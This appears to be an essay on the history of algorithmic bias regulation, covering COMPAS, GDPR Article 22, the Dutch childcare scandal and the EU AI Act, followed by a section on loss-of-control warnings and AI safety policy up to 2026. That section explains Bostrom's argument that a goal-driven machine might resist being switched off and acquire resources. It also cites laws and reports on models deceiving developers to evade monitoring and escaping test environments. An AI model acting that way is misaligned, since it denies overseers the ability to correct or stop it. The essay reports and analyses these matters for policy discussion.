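Eight years after the finding against St George's, two American researchers, the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, published "Bias in Computer Systems" (July 1996), a general account of how computer systems can be unfair. They defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a credit program that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is biased, but one that turns down people who rarely pay their bills is not, because it is systematic without being unfair.

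Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 systems and classified bias by its origin. One kind, preexisting bias, comes from society or from the people who commission and write the program. For example, a loan program might mark down everyone from a neighbourhood its designers consider undesirable. The admissions program at St George's also had preexisting bias, because it copied the panel's prejudice.

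Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or the method. In the 1980s, American travel agents booked flights through systems that two airlines owned. A screen could show only a few flights at a time, and agents mostly booked from the first screen. Any rule for ordering the flights therefore favoured some airlines over others, even if nobody intended it to.

Emergent bias appears after people start using a system, because its users or their circumstances change. The program that matches new American doctors with hospitals dates from the early 1950s, when few women studied medicine. As their numbers grew, more married doctors wanted jobs in the same city as their spouses, and the program served these couples badly. Testing before release can catch the first two kinds of bias, but to catch emergent bias, a regulator has to keep checking the system while it is in use.

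The two researchers wanted engineers to judge systems by freedom from bias as well as reliability, accuracy and efficiency. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates algorithmic bias as a full academic subject to the late 1990s and describes the paper's categories. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had already dealt with one of the paper's examples in 1984, when it banned airlines from favouring their own flights on booking screens. But the board was protecting competition between airlines, and nobody extended the rule to other programs. Almost twenty years passed before governments discussed biased algorithms as a general problem.

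### What changed between 2014 and 2016

By the early 2010s, many lenders, employers, police forces and courts were using statistical predictions about people, and machine learning was making such predictions cheaper and harder to explain. On 1 May 2014, eighteen years after Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper, a White House working group published a report on "big data". The group, led by John Podesta, an adviser to President Barack Obama, warned that analysing large data sets could undermine civil rights protections in housing, credit, jobs and education.

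The White House published a second report in May 2016, on credit, hiring, university admissions and criminal justice, and a third in October, on artificial intelligence in general. All three recommended research, better design and closer attention from agencies, but they created no new rights for rejected applicants or new duties for companies.

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that scores predicting whether offenders would commit more crimes might be introducing bias into the courts, according to ProPublica (2016), a non-profit American news organisation. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the scores. Two years later the commission told ProPublica that it was not analysing them for bias, so ProPublica did its own study.

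### COMPAS in Broward County

The reporters chose COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe. The company calculated it from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants gave or officials filled in from criminal records. None of the questions was about race. Scores ran from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

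ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. They then compared errors for 7,214 people, counting both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

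| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. When the reporters counted only the high scores, the ratio rose to about three.

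Northpointe told ProPublica that it rejected the results, and refused to disclose its exact calculations because they were proprietary. In July 2016 three of its researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, published a full reply. They argued that the right test was whether Black and white people with the same risk label reoffended at the same rate. The rates were roughly equal, with about six in ten people in each group who had a higher-risk label reoffending.

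The data had a flaw that neither side had noticed. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the flaw also lowers the share of labels that proved correct, but it hardly changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

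### Why both sides could be right

The two tests of fairness conflict whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people labeled high-risk reoffend, and the score misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
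| All high-risk labels, if 60% are correct | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = about 17% |

The same steps give a general formula. Let p be the reoffending rate, PPV the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, FNR the share of reoffenders missed and FPR the false positive rate. Then

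FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a prediction tool has the same false negative rate for two groups, and the same share of its positive predictions are correct in each. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group, the tool's false positive rates must differ, unless every positive prediction is correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result in 2016.

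By the formula, the difference in recorded reoffending rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If white defendants had reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants and nothing else had changed, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap arises mainly because the score flagged 72% of the Black reoffenders but only 52% of the white ones.

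ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore answering different questions, and arithmetic can't settle which one matters more. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely it is to be correct, and Northpointe could reply that this likelihood was about the same for Black and white defendants. But a defendant who will not reoffend cares about his chance of being labelled dangerous anyway, which ProPublica had shown depended heavily on his race.

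It also assumes that the recorded reoffending rate is accurate, although the data recorded only arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true difference in reoffending between the groups is smaller than the recorded one. A label that looks equally accurate for both groups would then be less accurate for Black defendants, which would weaken Northpointe's defence.

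A court could bring the false positive rates closer together by requiring a higher score before labelling a Black defendant high risk. But it would then miss more Black reoffenders and treat two people with the same score differently because of race, which American law would probably forbid. Legislators who order a company to make its program fair therefore have to say which kind of fairness they mean.

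In July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on the use of risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score and nobody would tell him how Northpointe had calculated it. The court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges could consider a score but could not let it decide a sentence. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges of its limits, including doubts about how it classified minority offenders. This requirement was enforceable, but it was only a duty to warn, and France had gone further in 1978 by barring courts from basing such decisions on automated personality profiles.

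### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, a month before ProPublica's study, and it took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

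Most of this came from the 1995 directive. The GDPR differed mainly in enforcement. It applies directly in every member state, and a company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The word "solely" kept the loophole from the earlier laws, although European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a clerk's routine approval of the computer's result does not count as human involvement.

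Credit scoring revealed another gap. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused credit to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and asked it to delete false data, but got only a general explanation. SCHUFA maintained that the lenders made the decisions, but the lenders did not know how the score worked. If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either of them.

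OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, whose office the state's pioneering 1970 law had created, and went to court when the commissioner took no action. The German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the credit bureau and the lender then have to comply with Article 22.

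The ruling did not ban credit scores, and the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national law validly permitted them, according to the law firm Michalsons. The ruling made it harder for two companies to evade Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The ruling came five and a half years after the GDPR took effect and 28 years after the directive introduced the same kind of right.

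The GDPR's wording may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including one that would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EU governments agreed their own position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

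### New York City's laws

New York City passed what was probably the first American law about government algorithms. James Vacca, a member of the city council, wanted agencies to publish the source code of programs that made decisions about people, and to let the public test them with their own data. Officials objected on grounds of security and cost. The version that became law in January 2018 only set up a task force to make recommendations. Some of its members complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used. The task force published general recommendations in November 2019, but did not include a list of the systems.

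The city's next law, Local Law 144 of 2021, set rules for private employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. An employer must have an independent auditor check its tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

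The auditor uses the same calculation as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though, so an employer whose tool falls well below four-fifths need only publish the figure and can keep using the tool. But anyone who sues the employer can use the published figure as evidence, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for disclosures required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city interpreted this narrowly. An employer could decide that its tool was exempt, and outsiders could not tell whether it was right. The researchers called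 this "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A department that relies on complaints will learn little about hiring software, because candidates rarely know when a program has rejected them.

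### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim a government benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to score claims by the risk that they were wrong. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, without seeing why the program had selected them.

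Parents who made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to prove they had paid part of the fee, could lose the benefit for the whole year. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused payment plans to parents it believed had acted deliberately. It wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and on 15 January 2021 Mark Rutte's government resigned over it.

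The program was only partly to blame. It helped decide who was checked, but the demand for full repayment came from the tax authority's strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Officials also ran separate fraud investigations that singled out groups of parents, some of them by origin. A fair program would have spread the investigations more evenly, but families would still have faced financial ruin over small mistakes.

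An enforceable law did apply to the discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority found in July 2020 that the tax authority had processed people's nationality unlawfully, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly under the GDPR. By then, discriminatory risk scoring had been going on for years. As at St George's, the rule already existed, but the people it protected did not know how the program worked. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal while the EU was preparing its proposal for a law on AI, and the law's supporters could cite the scandal as an example of what a biased system could do to families.

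### From the OECD principles to a European law

Governments also tried to agree on general principles. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI. Its members and six other countries, 42 in all, agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be secure and safe, and be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results. They also agreed that someone should be accountable for it.

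The recommendation is not legally binding, so a person rejected by a biased program cannot sue under it, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. The White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022, which called for protection from algorithmic discrimination, had no legal force either. But the OECD's work helped shape later law. In 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU's legislators adopted a very similar one to determine what their law covers.

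The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It became law in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, 28 years after Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper. In *AI Act*, the Commission calls the law the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The law regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and sorts them into four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act requires | When it applies |
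|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; recognising emotions at work or school; predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime | Nobody may sell or use them for these purposes, with some exceptions | February 2025 for the first eight bans, 2 December 2026 for a ninth |
| High | Sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring credit, deciding on public benefits; safety parts of regulated products | Checks before sale and continuing duties for makers and users | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
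| Limited | Chatbots; realistic fake images, video and audio | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label its output | 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to add machine-readable marks |
| Minimal | Spam filters; most video games | No special duties | Not applicable |

Most of the programs in the debate over bias would count as high risk. St George's scored applicants for admission to its medical school, SCHUFA scores people for credit, and the Dutch authority checked claims for a public benefit. A score like COMPAS would probably be high risk too, since it uses a person's criminal record as well as a profile.

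The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to identify its risks, examine the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works, keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Public bodies and some companies, including lenders, must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Most violations of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and using a banned system can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7%. The Act does not specify whether a system should meet ProPublica's or Northpointe's test of fairness, and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

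### The AI Act in December 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write those standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without the standards, each company has to work out for itself what counts as adequate data or oversight.

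Many member states were also slow to appoint authorities to enforce the Act. The EU responded by amending it, with Parliament voting for the changes on 16 June 2026 and the final law dated 8 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The legislators said that keeping the old dates would have raised costs too much because standards and authorities were missing.

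They also added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Another change weakened an existing duty. Organisations must now take measures to help staff who work with AI learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it well enough.

One amendment should make bias easier to find. European law strictly limits the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, so a company may lack the data to check whether its program treats ethnic groups equally. The original Act let makers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, if no other data would do and they deleted it afterwards. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems. A school that, like St George's,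 has no record of its applicants' race could now collect and use such data where strictly necessary, but Article 4a does not require anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias.

The parts of the Act that already apply are enforceable. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and that national authorities share responsibility for the rest. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks that include losing control of them.

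In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argued that the EU had only given itself more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and the amendments are mostly cosmetic. She is right that the main duties survive and will be as demanding in 2027 as in 2026. Companies would have struggled to meet them on the original date, so some delay was reasonable. But the delay hurts job seekers and borrowers, who had no part in the missed deadlines.

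The delay also exempts more systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

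If a program rejects a graduate's job application in Paris in December 2026, the graduate can therefore rely on ordinary discrimination law and, provided no person took a real part in the decision, on Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's rules for hiring software will not apply for another year, and they may never apply to that program if its maker does not change the design.

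## Warnings about advanced AI and the official response, 2014 to 2026

For more than half a century after Wiener's 1960 article, hardly any official considered what to do about machines that people could not control. The subject returned to public attention in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom explained why a machine might resist its owner, which Wiener had not done when he compared machines with slaves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a shorter version of Bostrom's argument in 2008.

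Bostrom argued that a machine could resist being switched off and acquire resources without resentment or a wish for power. Suppose a machine runs Wiener's bottle factory, can make plans, and has the single goal of producing as many bottles as possible. It will produce fewer if somebody switches it off, so a plan that prevents this scores higher. Money, electricity and faster computers help with almost any goal, so plans that acquire them also tend to score higher. This is a reply to Samuel, who had felt safe because machines have no will. But it assumes that the builder failed to make obedience part of the goal, and that the machine understands its situation well enough to plan around an off switch, which no machine did in 2014.

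### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI research. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind signed it, as did thousands of others. They asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached list of research topics included how people could keep control of a system once it was running. The signatories were addressing other researchers and did not ask for a law.

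On 28 June 2016 the White House science office and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop in Pittsburgh on the safety and control of AI. This was probably the first official inquiry into loss of control, if a workshop counts as one, and it came 56 years after Wiener's article. That October, the White House's report on AI concluded that machines with general intelligence were at least decades away and that fears about superintelligent ones should have little effect on current policy. Michie's group had reached much the same conclusion at Villa Serbelloni in 1972.

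### Two statements and a hearing in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, which called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk and Russell signed again, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

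The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published the second statement, a single sentence, on 30 May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of the three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Company leaders could sign it more easily than the March letter because it did not ask them to take any specific action.

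On 16 May, between the two statements, a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, withdraw licences from companies that broke its rules, and require independent audits. The agency might test whether a model could copy itself and escape. Edmund Berkeley had suggested a regulator for thinking machines 74 years earlier. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted safety reviews before release.

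One exchange shows how easily the older concern about jobs could displace the concern about control. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman had been thinking of jobs, which were the senator's own "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs in reply, and Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that his industry would do significant harm to the world.

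### An executive order and a summit

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made unenforceable promises to the White House to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect the models from theft.

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government about the training, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order did not give officials the power to stop a model. The dangers it listed included models that might evade human control by deceiving people. It was probably the first binding measure anywhere to address loss of control specifically, 63 years after Wiener's article.

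President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. Neither issuing nor revoking it required a vote in Congress.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked during the war. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their declaration also mentioned problems of control, but it created no legal duties. Britain set up a public institute to test advanced models, but the institute depended on companies to give it access.

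At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The focus shifted at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

### California's two bills

California, where most of the leading American AI laboratories are based, tried to regulate AI itself. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

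Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work but miss a small one in a dangerous setting. This objection is good for models that help run a power grid or a hospital, but weaker for loss of control, since a model capable enough to evade its operators could be dangerous wherever it ran.

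Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

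Developers must publish a report on each new model before releasing it, and must not punish employees who warn of serious danger. They must also tell the state about critical incidents, including injuries that result from losing control of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI models, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November, and Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency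 AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) summarises them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer, with a legal duty to take reasonable care | The developer | The state |
| Independent checks | A yearly audit | None required | Testing throughout training, development and use |
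| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | More reporting than now |

The recommendations partly answer Wiener's objection that an operator may not know when to use an off switch, because officials could use independent tests and incident reports to judge when to act. These measures would not help if a model behaved well in every test and then caused harm within minutes.

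The state would also be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its successor without human input. I. J. Good called this process an intelligence explosion in 1965, 61 years before an American state proposed to limit it. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to pursue legislation quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

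According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Trump ordered the Commerce Department in December 2025 to list state AI laws that conflict with his lighter approach to regulation, so that a federal task force could challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could override one.

### The export controls of June 2026

Trump's policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic withheld it from the public. By early May, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

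Trump signed an order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works as follows:

1. Officials design secret tests of how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
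3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence. It also covers less than Biden's order did. A model good at deceiving its operators but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review.

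Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national, even one living in the United States, use either of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW noted that the ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

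A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in Fable 5, which he said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the legal basis for the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

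Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. The think tank, a liberal critic of Trump, concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate.

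Its stronger complaint is about secrecy. Officials reportedly completed the review framework in early August but did not publish it, and it was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed it again. A company therefore cannot know what standard its model must meet. The think tank imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the other party's. Dubarle had worried in 1948 about a government with this kind of advantage over everyone else.

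The legal journal Just Security points out that the June order could not lawfully have created a compulsory licensing system without support from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The controls on Anthropic were binding, but they rested on powers over exports. They governed foreigners' access to two models and set no rules for how developers should keep a model under control.

### Congress and the midterms

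Fear of losing control of AI became prominent in Congress in the late summer of 2026. The California announcement mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill by September, partly because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic.

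That month the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Congress as far from agreement.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force". Hashim and Irwin (2026) note in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that at its first meeting, in October, the force commissioned a report on risks that included the control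 of models. The administration opposed regulation but was studying the danger Wiener had described.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. The next morning, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that he expected them to hold up to 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 261 of the 435 in the House. He predicted that a law with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models would pass early in 2027.

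With 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thought Trump might sign after such a defeat. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hoped the likely veto would push Congress towards light rules that dealt with the main concerns without harming innovation.

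Public fear of AI gives legislators less reason to act than it otherwise would, because few voters rank AI as their top issue. In one September poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents in an October poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote.

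### Fast attention and fragile rules

| Official act | Warning it followed | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House workshop, June 2016 | Open letter, January 2015 | 17 months | No rule |
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | 8 weeks | No law |
| Companies' promises to the White House, July 2023 | Statement on extinction, May 2023 | 7 weeks | Voluntary |
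| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Letter calling for a pause | 7 months | Binding, revoked after 15 months |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Statement on extinction | 5 months | Voluntary |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Statement on extinction | 15 months | Vetoed |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Statement on extinction | 28 months | Binding, in force |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | 2 months | Voluntary |
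| Export controls, June 2026 | Announcement of Mythos | 2 months | Binding, lifted after 18 days |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | Alarm over incidents, September 2026 | 2 months | Not yet law |

Officials who act after a warning are not necessarily responding to it. The senators who held a hearing in May 2023 had used ChatGPT themselves, and might have held it without any warning letter. Still, since 2023 officials have usually responded to warnings within months.

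The binding rules are much less impressive. Of the three American rules in the table, only SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, and it lets each developer write its own safety plan. The EU's rules on losing control of the most advanced models were also in force. The fastest binding measures came from presidents and their departments, who could withdraw them just as fast. SB 53 took the longest to enact, and it may have lasted because a legislature would have to vote to repeal it.

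### The dispute over the warnings

Some researchers think even a few months may be too slow. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year. He thought people would probably need to slow its development. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him and reports that some people in AI safety have given up on legislation altogether. Hashim considers this premature, partly because he thinks states may act faster than Congress. But if superintelligence does arrive within a year, a law that took as long as SB 53 would come too late.

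Other researchers think such warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made this objection days after the letter of March 2023. They argued that regulators should address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies, rather than imagined future minds.

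Some evidence contradicts the claim that warnings about catastrophic risks distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments do not show how legislators divide their time, which was Gebru and Bender's main concern.

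The American record does not fit a simple trade-off between the two causes either. Biden's order covered both discrimination and loss of control, and Trump revoked all of it. His administration later weakened the rules on disparate impact. But SB 53 does nothing for a job applicant rejected by a biased program, so a government can protect people from one danger and neglect the other.

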